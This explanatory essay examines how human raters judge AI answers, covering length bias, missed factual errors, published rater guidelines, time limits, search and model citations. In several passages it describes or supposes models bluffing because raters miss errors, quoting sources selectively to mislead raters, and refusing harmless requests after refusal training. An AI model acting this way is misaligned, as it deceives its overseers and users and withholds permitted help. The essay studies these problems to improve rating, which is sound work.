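In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which covers another leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If being shown on the left or right made no difference, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer was favoured by odds of about 3.4 to 1. Spread evenly over 2,000 tokens, that is only 0.06 log-odds per 100 tokens. The exchange rate in the invented example, which uses 0.4 per 100 words, would therefore be far too low for answers this long. The win rates come from before Scale AI's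 adjustments, so they include any real advantage that longer answers had.

Some influences on votes have nothing to do with the text of the answers. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) added two corrections in May 2026 for votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. A developer's own regression should at least include the answer's position on the screen, unless the developer randomises it.

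None of these leaderboard regressions includes a count of verified errors. After style control, each model's score reflects its average accuracy along with everything else voters like about it. The score can't show how people voted when an otherwise good model got a particular date wrong.

### Errors against length in controlled pairs

An experiment can directly compare how errors and length affect ratings. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the number and seriousness of factual errors, the quality of the English and the length. They reviewed the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit the intended description. Then 377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 people the researchers call experts made 200.

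Wu and Aji reported the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess and resemble the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. Two types of answer with equal ratings are equally likely to win a comparison, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The table shows six of the 12 types.

| Type of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
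| One minor error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd rated answers with three major errors above short correct answers, and slightly above correct answers in poor English. The crowd's ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time, compared with 31% for the experts' ratings. The major errors were not subtle. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

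These ratings allow a rough estimate of how much extra length offsets an error. For the crowd, three major errors lowered an answer's rating by 66 points, and halving its length lowered it by 121. If both effects were linear, about 9 extra words would offset one major error. For the experts, the drops were 270 and 133 points, so it would take about 34 words. Neither estimate would hold for long answers, because the second 50 words of an answer probably add more than the tenth 50. The difference between the groups is more informative, although the experts' ratings rest on only about 33 comparisons per type of answer. The experts also weren't specialists in the subjects. Wu and Aji chose them for holding at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

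Crowd raters seem to have penalized errors so little mainly because they didn't notice them. In a second round, Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, so raters who had noticed errors but cared more about detail could mark false answers down for accuracy alone. Short answers still received nearly the same accuracy rating whether they were correct (963) or had several major errors (955). Raters therefore still need to check facts, even when asked about accuracy separately.

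Wu and Aji's long answers contained more material than the short ones, so the crowd may have rewarded content rather than length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of presentation. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Because rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, they had the model rewrite the exaggerated version to remove the exaggeration, then compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the task needed technical knowledge.

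Excluding ties and split votes, the majority of people preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs (30 of 89) and the version with more jargon in only 20.9% (19 of 91). But people preferred the more structured version about as often as the reward models in the study, which chose it 89.5% of the time.

The evidence on length is weaker than it looks from the percentage. The published agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs, so few pairs had an obvious winner. The judges also had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them read more critically than ordinary raters. The rewriting did not always isolate length, either. In the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise adds claims about cortisol and 30 minutes of daily activity, and its clumsy wording may have put off some judges.

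Ordinary preference data can mislead about how much raters like jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the experiment. The questions and raters differed, but confounding could also explain much of the gap. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with more precise or more expert content, and a regression that doesn't include a measure of that content would attribute its effect to the jargon.

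### When length and clarity are merits

Raters who favour long, well-organised answers may be right. An extra paragraph can cover an exception that the short answer leaves out, and headings help readers find the part they need. Crowdworkers who explained their choices for *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) often preferred GPT-4's answers to human-written ones because GPT-4's were longer, more elegant and more informative. When they preferred the human answer, it was because it was concise. In Wu and Aji's study, level of detail was one of the judging criteria, so some preference for length was to be expected.

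The PRISM data also support this view. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written feedback for requests about length and found that 24% of participants had asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, while 7% had asked for a shorter one. Their search missed about four in five such requests, so the true shares are probably higher. Participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight when rating answers in other conversations. For these people at least, the weight on length partly reflects a preference they would openly endorse.

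Other preferences are harder to defend. When Wu and Aji asked the crowd about accuracy alone, long correct answers received 1056 points and short correct answers 963, so the long one would win about 63% of the time even though neither contained an error. Scale AI found that users even favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. The slower models may also have been better in ways the regression did not capture.

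A regression on ordinary answers can't settle which part of the length weight is merit, however many votes it includes. The developer has to vary words and information separately. For each question, a writer can prepare three correct answers:

- a short answer;
- a padded answer, which states the same facts in twice as many words;
- a fuller answer, as long as the padded one, which uses the space for relevant and verified facts.

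Raters are rewarding length if they prefer the padded answer to the short one, and information if they prefer the fuller answer to the padded one. The writer can then plant the same error in a copy of each version, so the developer can measure separately how much padding and useful content each make up for an error in raters' judgments. Raters should see only one pair per question, in random order, for the same reason as in a planted-error test.

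Clarity needs a different comparison, because a clearer answer is better even if it contains no new facts. The developer can present the same sentences as plain paragraphs and with headings, give each version to different readers, and ask them questions about the content. The formatting has a real benefit if the readers who saw the headings answer faster or more accurately, but not if they only feel better informed.

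Neither design shows whether raters would knowingly accept an error in exchange for a fuller answer. The developer can test this by having raters choose between a short correct answer and a fuller one with an error, then showing them the fact-checkers' findings for both answers and letting them choose again. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters first choose the answer with the error, and that 20 of them still choose it after seeing the findings. Those 20 knowingly accepted the error to get the fuller answer. The other 40 had first chosen it because of a false belief about the answer, and the regression had counted their choices as a preference for length.

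The second choice is also biased, because pointing out an error makes it more prominent than anything else in the answer, so the notes should also list what the short answer leaves out. The exercise makes raters more alert, so it should be run in a separate batch whose verdicts stay out of the training data. The batch should also cover different kinds of question, since a rater might reasonably forgive a wrong founding date in a useful history of a town but not a wrong dose in an equally useful answer about a medicine.

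## Writing the instruction to check facts

A developer who finds that raters miss errors, or forgive too many of them, will probably try changing the guidelines first, because adding a sentence takes little effort. Several sets of guidelines are public, at least in part. Most call for accurate answers, but they differ in how they rank accuracy against helpfulness, and none gives raters a procedure for checking whether a claim is true.

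### What published guidelines ask

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but it put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The evaluation therefore can't show what training on rankings that put truthfulness first would have achieved. OpenAI was considering such training, but warned that a model taught to refuse some requests might start refusing harmless ones.

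The evaluation instructions define a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. It doesn't go along with a false premise or add details to a summary that aren't in the original text. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading, because the answer should point out that she didn't. For most tasks, truthfulness matters more than helpfulness, but raters should choose the less truthful answer if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

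OpenAI also screened its contractors by comparing their rankings and their flagging of sensitive text with its researchers' own, grading the replies they wrote to sensitive prompts, and asking which kinds of sensitive speech they could recognise. None of this directly tested whether they could find a factual error. InstructGPT nevertheless invented details about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-3, on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, but raters could check those details against the text on their screens.

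Anthropic left more to its raters' judgment. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking. Raters often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, which they could have found out by clicking them.

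*Train an AI Assistant to Be Helpful and Honest*, an undated instruction page published by the GitHub user jareddk, contains the same phrase and is probably a version of the page these raters saw. It warns that the AI may make up information and web addresses, and asks raters to fact-check "if you can", but also suggests treating the AI like a friend or an expert. Raters who were unsure could click a smaller button to record a weaker preference. Anthropic left the weakest preferences out of its training data. If the page does belong to that dataset, judgments from raters who admitted they couldn't tell which answer was true may have been discarded, while confident guesses counted as much as any other judgment.

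Asking raters for both helpfulness and honesty also leaves them without a rule for when the two conflict, which is common. On a separate test, the reward model trained on Anthropic's data made three confident mistakes, each time scoring a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer with misleading information above one that admitted ignorance. Three cases don't establish a pattern, but a rater trying to follow the guidelines would have had trouble with them too, because the thorough answer looks more helpful even though the other is more honest.

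Google asked for only limited fact-checking from the people who rated answers by Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, according to internal guidelines described in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023). Raters had to make sure answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, but could rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search. For judgments of helpfulness, the guidelines told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines described this error as verifiably incorrect but minor in context.

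Besides film trivia, the instructions included an example about evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Contractors told Alba that they assessed such subjects without specific expertise. Google replied that some workers worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead, that ratings didn't directly affect its models' output, and that it had other ways of promoting accuracy. It is reasonable to have some raters judge only presentation, as long as the developer doesn't later treat their ratings as evidence that the answers were true.

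Accuracy can also disappear when one project adapts another's guidelines. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) drew partly on OpenAI's document, but asked raters to choose the answer they personally found more useful and didn't mention accuracy. Raters who didn't know a topic could do light research or skip the task. In Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template from a company that recruits raters, accuracy comes second, between helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters write their own prompts within their field of expertise. The template tells them to avoid yes/no questions and encourage detailed answers, which gives them more claims to check.

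| Guidelines | Rank of accuracy | Checking expected | When a rater can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, final evaluation | Above helpfulness for most tasks | No procedure | Tie, if it is unclear which answer would do more harm |
| Anthropic | Alongside helpfulness | Fact-check "if you can" | Weaker preference |
| Google Bard | One criterion among several | Own knowledge or quick search | Not reported |
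| Lambert | Not mentioned | Light research on unfamiliar topics | Skip, or slight preference |
| Mercor | Below helpfulness | No procedure | Not covered |

The order of priorities may matter less than it appears. A rater who knows that an answer gives the wrong dose is unlikely to call it helpful, so even a helpfulness-first rule penalises serious errors that raters notice. The order mainly affects errors that leave an answer useful, such as the wrong film date, and neither order helps with errors that raters miss.

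### Decisions that a directive has to settle

Raters need a definition of an error. OpenAI's covers misleading statements and false premises, which someone checking only names and dates would overlook. Mercor also requires an accurate answer to include all relevant information. But if omissions count as inaccuracies, longer answers will tend to look more accurate, so raters will again favor length. It is safer to treat an omission as a lack of helpfulness, unless it makes the rest of the answer dangerous, as leaving out a drug interaction can.

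How much a minor error should count is harder to decide. Google's treatment of the film date can be defended, because someone who wants to know who Michael Jackson was loses little from the error. Even under OpenAI's supposedly stricter rule, the same answer could win if it were much more helpful than its rival. But Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, objected in Alba's report that tolerating such errors makes chatbots more likely to give wrong details that seem correct. Niwa and colleagues' data support her concern, since 72% of the known errors in their data were in claims that didn't directly answer the question. If raters ignore all of those, their ratings will do little to teach the model to get supporting details right. A reasonable compromise is to let minor errors decide between answers that are otherwise close.

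A rule that an answer with any error loses to one with none would be simpler, but it favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with three claims is free of errors 94% of the time, and one with twelve claims 78% of the time. Under the rule, the short answer would win in about 20% of pairs and the long one in about 5%, and other criteria would decide the rest. A model trained on these ratings could learn to leave out useful detail. OpenAI's exception for much more helpful answers avoids the problem, but raters have to decide for themselves what "slightly less truthful" means. Defining a major error by its consequences for the user gives them a more concrete standard.

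Some claims remain unsettled however long a rater searches. Niwa and colleagues' professional annotators couldn't settle 29% of the claims they checked. Treating every such claim as false penalises obscure truths, while treating it as true rewards the model for inventing things nobody can check. The best default is to give such claims neither credit nor penalty. References are an exception, because a real paper or court case can normally be found, so one that a rater can't find after a proper search should count as an error.

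Lambert's raters could skip unfamiliar topics, but people who wrongly believe they know a topic won't skip it. It is better to have raters skip a question when their choice depends on a claim they tried and failed to settle. The developer should then send the question to a specialist, or difficult subjects will gradually disappear from the training data. Raters paid per task also need to be paid for skips, because otherwise they earn more by guessing.

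### A short directive and a worked example

The following directive settles these points. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested this exact wording.

1. Before choosing, list the claims in each answer that the user's question depends on, and any others that could cause harm if they are wrong. Add the one further claim that the screen highlights at random.
2. Look up each claim in a reliable source outside the two answers, and open any link that an answer cites. Paste the address and the sentence that settles the claim.
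3. Mark each claim correct, wrong or unsettled. Mark a cited source that you cannot find as wrong. Confidence, length and layout are not evidence.
4. An error is major if it gives the user a wrong answer to the question or could lead to harm. Any other error is minor.
5. If only one answer has a major error, choose the other. If both do, select "both wrong". If neither does, choose the more helpful answer and use minor errors to decide close cases.
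6. Give no credit for unsettled claims. If your choice depends on one, select "cannot decide". You will receive the same pay, and a specialist will take over.

The first step includes a randomly chosen claim so that any supporting detail might be checked, without raters having to check everything. If an answer has eight supporting claims, each has only a one-in-eight chance of being checked, but the model can't learn which ones are safe to get wrong.

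Suppose a user asks what *Moonwalker* is and when it came out. Answer A is "It's a film starring Michael Jackson. I think it came out in 1988." Answer B states firmly that *Moonwalker* is a 1983 film, describes how Jackson's character protects children from a crime boss, and adds that one dance scene took six weeks to rehearse. The year is believable because Jackson first performed the moonwalk on television in 1983.

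The rater looks up the release date, finds 1988 and pastes the sentence that gives it. The user asked for the date, so B's error is major and A wins, despite its hesitant tone and lack of detail. B gets no credit for the rehearsal claim if the rater can't confirm it. If the user had asked who Michael Jackson was and both answers had given a sound account of his life, the same wrong date would have been minor. B could then have won by being clearly more helpful, but A would have won if the two were close in helpfulness.

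The directive also favours an honest "I don't know" over a wrong answer, while a correct answer still beats the admission because it is more helpful. Whether this discourages a model from bluffing depends on how many errors raters notice. Let c be the chance that the model's answer is correct and d the chance that a rater notices if it is wrong. If raters prefer any answer that seems correct to an admission of ignorance, then

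P(answer beats "I don't know") = 1 − d(1 − c)

If raters notice every error, answering wins more often than admitting ignorance only when the model is right more than half the time. If they notice 80% of errors, answering wins more often when the model is right more than 37.5% of the time. If they notice fewer than half, answering wins more often even for a model that is never right. An instruction to rank admitting ignorance above a confident falsehood will therefore still reward bluffing if raters miss most falsehoods.

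### What a directive achieves by itself

There is little evidence that written instructions make raters notice more errors. Anthropic's researchers presumed that telling raters to reward honesty explained why their models became somewhat more honest, but they had no comparison group without that instruction. Hosking and colleagues told their error raters to look facts up, and the raters still left most errors unmarked, but nobody knows how many more they would have missed without that instruction.

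In an appendix, Hosking and colleagues more directly compare raters who checked for errors with raters who didn't. The first group marked the errors in each text and then gave it an overall score. For almost every type of error, their scores correlated more strongly with the error marks than the other group's scores did. The researchers call this a priming effect, meaning that looking for particular errors influenced the overall score.

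The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the same people supplied the marks and the scores. A rater who thinks a date is wrong will mark it and lower the score, while a rater in the other group may think the date is right. Suppose that perceived errors correlate with a rater's own scores at −0.4 in both groups, and that perceptions in the two groups correlate at 0.5. One group's marks would correlate with the other group's scores at only −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2. Even without priming, the correlation would be twice as strong within a group as between groups.

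The average scores are also inconclusive. In the first experiment, raters who had checked for errors gave lower scores to two of the four models and to the human-written texts, and almost unchanged scores to the other two models. In the second experiment, they scored all five models 0.02 to 0.11 points higher. With checking, the top-scoring model in the first experiment was MPT 30B instead of Falcon 40B. But raters had marked more factual errors in MPT's texts (5.6%) than in Falcon's (4.2%), so a greater concern for facts doesn't explain the change. MPT's texts had fewer irrelevant passages and misrepresented the request less often. The differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

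None of the studies cited here gave comparable groups of raters the same task with instructions that differed only on accuracy. A developer can run that experiment during ordinary work by randomly assigning raters to three versions of the guidelines. One version doesn't mention accuracy, another ranks it first, and the third requires raters to look up the claim that decides the comparison before they choose. Each group then judges the same pairs of answers with planted errors.

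The required size of the trial depends on which version of the instruction the developer wants to test. In the ambulance example, where raters noticed 40% of errors, a perfectly effective ranking rule raised the correct answer's chance of winning from 54% to 58%. Detecting that difference takes about 2,400 independent judgments per group, by the sample-size formula for planted-error tests. If an instruction to look things up raised detection from 40% to 60%, the correct answer would win 66% of the time, and about 260 judgments per group would be enough. A small trial could therefore miss the effect of a ranking rule. The developer should also repeat the measurement after a few weeks, because raters may follow a new instruction more carefully at first.

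### Written reasons and source links

Many developers ask raters to justify their choices in writing, as Mercor's template does. A supervisor can then read the reasons and reject lazy work. This helps with fact-checking only if a good reason shows that the rater examined the answers. An experiment on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice, casts doubt on that.

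Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people recruited online to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each, drawn from Anthropic's dataset. After some of their choices, participants saw one answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Their explanations for the undetected swaps were as long as those for choices they had actually made, and took about as much time to write.

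One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information". A supervisor reading that comment would probably have concluded that the participant had considered the facts.

Most of the undetected cases were less dramatic. Wu used language models to classify the 200 explanations, and then reviewed the results by hand.

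| Content of the explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only a fifth of the explanations (42) clearly defended the answer that the participant had rejected. More than a third fitted the original choice, perhaps because participants wrote from memory without rereading the page, so those reasons may have been genuine. A supervisor can catch vague explanations by demanding specific details, but not the 42 that defended the rejected answer, because those were already specific. For example, one participant praised a clear list of steps that only the rejected answer contained.

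The 91% figure probably overstates how often participants were fooled. Eleven people made all 18 objections, and nine others described the swap only in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and kept quiet. Participants also agreed with the original raters' choices only 56.1% of the time, so in many pairs neither answer was obviously better, and one was easy to mistake for the other. The rejected answer appeared alone, whereas raters at work often see both answers throughout. Wu didn't ask anyone to check facts, so the study can't show how often raters who check facts write misleading reasons. It does show that people can write a fluent, specific reason for a choice they didn't make, so such a reason doesn't prove that they checked anything.

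When raters give a source link and the relevant sentence, anyone checking their work can open the page and see whether the sentence is there and whether it settles the claim. If the participant in the Lucifer case had needed to support "accurate" with a source, the search might have exposed the error, or at least produced a link that a supervisor could reject. No study cited here has compared links with written reasons, so the advantage of links is an inference.

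Supervisors can check a random sample of each rater's cases instead of opening every link. If a rater's evidence fails to support the verdict in 20% of cases, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one such case. If the rate is 5%, a sample of ten has only a 40% chance, and reaching 90% takes 45 cases.

Links can mislead too. The source may be wrong, or a rater who already likes an answer may search until some page agrees with it. A rater can also copy a link from the answer without opening it. Collecting evidence before the choice buttons become active makes it harder to choose first and look for support afterwards. In Wu's experiment, by contrast, participants gave reasons only after choosing. But finding a source takes time, and according to Alba, some of Google's contractors had as little as three minutes to audit an answer.

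## Giving raters time, a search engine and the model's sources

Checking a claim against a source takes minutes, and many raters have little time. A developer who tells raters to look things up also has to decide how long they get, where they may look, and whether a source the model cites counts as evidence.

### How long a long answer takes to check

Alba reports that Google's contractors had deadlines as short as three minutes, about the time Niwa and colleagues' annotators needed for a single claim. Later limits were longer but still tight, according to workers' own accounts in Bansal (2025), *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*. One Gemini rater said her limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. Another said she was first told that quality mattered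 more than speed. Supervisors then asked why she had spent an hour on one task, and two months later told her to "just get the numbers done".

At Niwa's rate, an answer with 20 claims takes one person an hour:

20 claims × 3 minutes = 60 minutes

20 claims × 2.50 dollars = 50 dollars

The researchers paid that price to an annotation company. Bansal gives 16 dollars an hour as the starting wage for general raters. Checking a pair of such answers takes two hours, which costs between 32 dollars in wages alone and 100 dollars at the company's price. If three people check every claim, as Niwa and colleagues arranged, the pair takes six hours of work.

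Even this is optimistic, because Niwa's annotators didn't have to search for evidence. In a trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a test set for fact-checking software, a fully focused annotator working without prepared evidence needed more than four hours for a text of about 400 words and 20 sentences. Finding evidence took the most time, particularly on unfamiliar topics. When software prepared the claims and evidence, annotators still took 15 to 30 minutes per answer, although the answers averaged only 73 words. These annotators did more than a rater would, since they also split sentences into claims, judged every retrieved passage and corrected the errors. Still, at the unaided speed, Bansal's rater would need five hours for the 500 words they had to check in 15 minutes.

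Checking goes much faster when someone else has done the preparation. Annotators for *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) labeled short facts taken from a paragraph as supported or not. They spent three to five minutes on each paragraph and were paid two dollars for it. Technical material takes longer. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), annotators took 15 to 20 minutes per sample to evaluate GPT-3's summaries of single medical documents.

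A simple model connects these times to the errors that raters catch. Suppose that two answers have 20 claims each and that one answer contains a single error. The rater checks claims at random, half from each answer, at three minutes per claim, and finds the error only by checking the claim it is in. In T minutes, the rater checks T/6 claims in the wrong answer, so the chance of noticing the error is

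d = (T / 6) / 20 = T / 120

If raters otherwise choose as they did in the ambulance example, the correct answer wins with probability 0.3 + 0.6d.

| Minutes per pair | Claims checked | Chance of noticing the error | Correct answer wins |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1 | 2.5% | 31.5% |
| 15 | 5 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 40 | 13 | 33% | 50% |
| 60 | 20 | 50% | 60% |
| 120 | 40 | 100% | 90% |

With 15 minutes, these raters would still favour the wrong answer, and they would need 40 minutes to reach even odds. Real raters should do better, because they already know some facts and can start with the claims that look doubtful.

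Raters can do better still by starting where the two answers disagree, since a single search may show which one is wrong. A pair with three disagreements takes nine minutes to check. This shortcut misses errors that both answers share, which are likely when the same model wrote both. A shared error shouldn't affect which answer is better, but if raters never find shared errors, the training data will contain nothing to discourage the model from making them.

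Raters also need a reason to use their time. A rater paid four dollars per task earns 16 dollars an hour by taking the full 15 minutes and 80 dollars an hour by finishing in three. A longer limit won't slow a rater who is already hurrying, so a developer who wants checking should pay by the hour. Hourly raters can also face pressure to hurry. Ed Stackhouse, a contractor on Bard, told Alba that software flagged raters for taking too long, which Google disputed. *FActScore* (2023), a study of errors in AI-written biographies, paid freelance fact-checkers 15 to 25 dollars an hour and admitted them only after a two-hour test. Google's contractors earned roughly the same, so careful checking doesn't necessarily require a much higher wage, but it does require many more hours.

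### Hurried and unhurried readers

None of the studies cited here varied how long raters had to compare the same model answers. The nearest evidence comes from reading comprehension. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected multiple-choice questions about articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and had crowdworkers from one pool of 45 answer them both with and without a time limit.

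In the timed version, a worker first read the question and its four options. The article then appeared for 40 seconds, long enough to skim it or search for a keyword, and the worker had five more seconds to choose. In the untimed version, workers spent 50 to 60 minutes reading the whole article and answering 20 questions about it, plus some about the quality of each item.

Timed workers chose the right answer 48.2% of the time, while untimed workers matched the accepted answer 91.2% of the time. Guessing among four options gives 25%. If workers either knew the answer or guessed at random, the share they knew was

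(0.482 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.31 with the time limit

(0.912 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.88 without it

The design of the study widened this gap. Question writers earned a bonus when most timed workers got a question wrong, so they had a reason to write questions that skimming couldn't answer. The untimed workers' choices also helped determine which answer the researchers accepted as correct. That probably didn't matter much, because the majority choice of three new readers matched the accepted answer 93.5% of the time.

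Practice partly made up for the short time limit. Timed workers got 39.5% of questions right in the first round and 58.4% in the last, though the limit stayed at 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues think the workers learned better ways to search the article. The questions probably hadn't become easier, because the question writers got feedback between rounds that helped them earn the bonus. Training raters to search could therefore be cheaper than giving them more time, at least up to a point.

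Extra time is less certain to help with fact-checking than with QuALITY's task. QuALITY workers had an article that contained the answer, so they would reach it if they kept reading. A rater can search for an hour and find nothing, and many of Niwa's claims remained unsettled even though nearly all of them came with candidate pages. QuALITY workers also knew what question to answer, while a rater must first suspect that a particular claim is wrong. More time may do little for readers who see nothing to doubt, like the crowdworkers in Hosking's study who read assertive answers.

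The study also compares only 45 seconds with no limit, so it can't show whether 15 minutes is nearly as good as an hour. A developer can find out by randomly giving raters 5, 15 or 45 minutes for the same pairs with planted errors. If extra time raises detection from 40% to 60%, about 95 independent judgments per group give the usual 80% chance of showing it. The developer should also record how much time raters use, because if those with 45 minutes finish in 12, the limit isn't what keeps them from finding more errors.

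### When a search engine helps

Access to the web doesn't guarantee that people will find errors. Kabir's programmers and Hosking's crowdworkers could all search online and still missed many errors. Neither study had a group that couldn't search, so neither shows how much searching helped. Earlier studies that used crowdworkers to detect misinformation had inconsistent results, according to La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues.

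Searching works best for a specific, settled fact that reliable sources record independently. A film's release date is easy to check because the studio, newspapers of the time and film archives all had their own reasons to record it. Searching works less well when most pages about a subject come from people who believe the false claim. For example, one question in Niwa's dataset is whether drinking baking soda cures cancer. Someone who types that claim into a search engine is likely to find pages by people who promote it as a cure, because they use those words more often than oncologists do.

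Niwa and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model turn each claim into keywords that government releases, news articles or official statistics would be likely to contain. To check a claim that a Japanese prefecture had asked people to stay away from an earthquake zone, for example, the model searched for the earthquake, the prefecture and the official phrase for non-essential travel. Raters can apply the same idea by leaving out the detail in doubt. They can search for "Moonwalker release date" rather than "Moonwalker 1983", which favours pages that contain the error.

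Repetition can make a false claim look well established. Suppose a page giving a certain date is three times as likely to appear if the date is right as if it is wrong. A rater who starts at even odds and finds three pages that each established the date independently should reach odds of 27 to 1, or 96%. If two of the pages copied the third, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. A rater who counts search results without checking where each page got its information will treat the second case like the first. Tracing a claim back to an original record is therefore more useful than collecting more pages that agree.

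A developer can also restrict where raters look. Niwa and colleagues' list of vetted domains, for example, leaves out blogs because it is often unclear who wrote them and who is responsible for their content. But a narrow list also leaves out true information. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) had three people check 786 facts from AI-written biographies with full access to the internet, and they agreed well (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). An automatic checker limited to Wikipedia matched their majority verdict only 70% of the time, which the researchers attribute mainly to Wikipedia's limited coverage. A rater with the same restriction would probably reject many true but obscure details.

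A workable compromise is to let raters search anywhere but base their verdict only on a source with its own access to the fact. If a blog post leads them to a court ruling, the ruling can count as the evidence. Raters also need to note the source's date, because a reliable page from two years ago may describe a tax rule that no longer applies. Answers to 39 of Niwa's 85 questions could change over time, some within days.

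Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results. According to Bansal, Google's summaries once suggested putting glue on pizza to keep the cheese from sliding off. A rater who relies on such a summary checks one model's claim against another's, and both may come from the same web pages. The rater should open the summary's source page and judge from that.

Some subjects are too specialized for a non-expert to check, even with a search engine. One of Bansal's sources had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics without knowing either subject, and another had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer. These raters can find a relevant page, but they may not know whether a treatment it describes suits the patient in the question. In December 2024, according to a TechCrunch report that Bansal cites, Google told contractors that they could no longer skip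 prompts outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. If the people who use the ratings don't see those notes, they will think the rating covers the whole answer.

A test with planted errors can exaggerate the benefit of a search engine. If a writer has changed a date, nearly every page a rater finds will contradict the new one. But the model may have learned its own errors from web pages, and a search may lead the rater to those same pages. To test search fairly, the developer should include errors the model made itself, some of them common on the web, and give search access to a random half of the raters. The test should also count the correct claims that raters reject, because a misleading page can convince a rater that a true claim is false.

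### From truth to support

A model that cites its sources spares the rater most of the searching. It also changes what raters have to judge, as *WebGPT* (2021) shows. WebGPT was an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web and listing references. To compare two answers, raters worked through these steps:

1. Read the first answer and its references.
2. Rate how trustworthy each reference is, if the answer relies on it.
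3. Mark each claim with how well it is supported and how relevant it is to the question.
4. Do the same for the second answer.
5. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of what they say given its level of support, and on coherence.
6. Give a final verdict on which answer is better.

OpenAI's raters had to judge only whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. OpenAI did not require them to research independently whether an answer was accurate, because it considered that difficult and subjective. But many popular misconceptions pass for common knowledge, so a rater who believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon would accept that claim without a reference.

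Only the final verdict entered the training data, and OpenAI treated "much better" and "better" as the same verdict. The other steps could affect the model only by making raters read more carefully before they chose. We can't know whether the steps had this effect without a comparison group of raters who skipped them.

GopherCite's raters had a narrower job because they judged whether a short quotation supported the answer. Comparing an answer with a quotation takes far less time than reading several web pages, but the model chooses the quotation. It can quote a sentence that supports its answer and leave out the next sentence that qualifies it.

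A quotation can mislead a rater by leaving out half a sentence. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected almost 18,000 answers that models had written from supplied texts, and had people mark every passage that the text didn't support. One source said that 3D ultrasounds in pregnancy work best between weeks 20 and 32, and that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer recommended weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures. A rater who saw the whole sentence could spot the mistake, but would probably have accepted the answer if the model had quoted only the first half.

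A model might also cite a small trial in which a drug worked and ignore three bigger trials in which it didn't. A rater who opens the cited page will find that the quotation is accurate and supports the claim. The rater wouldıdiscover the omission only by searching for other evidence, and WebGPT's raters didn't have to do that independent research.

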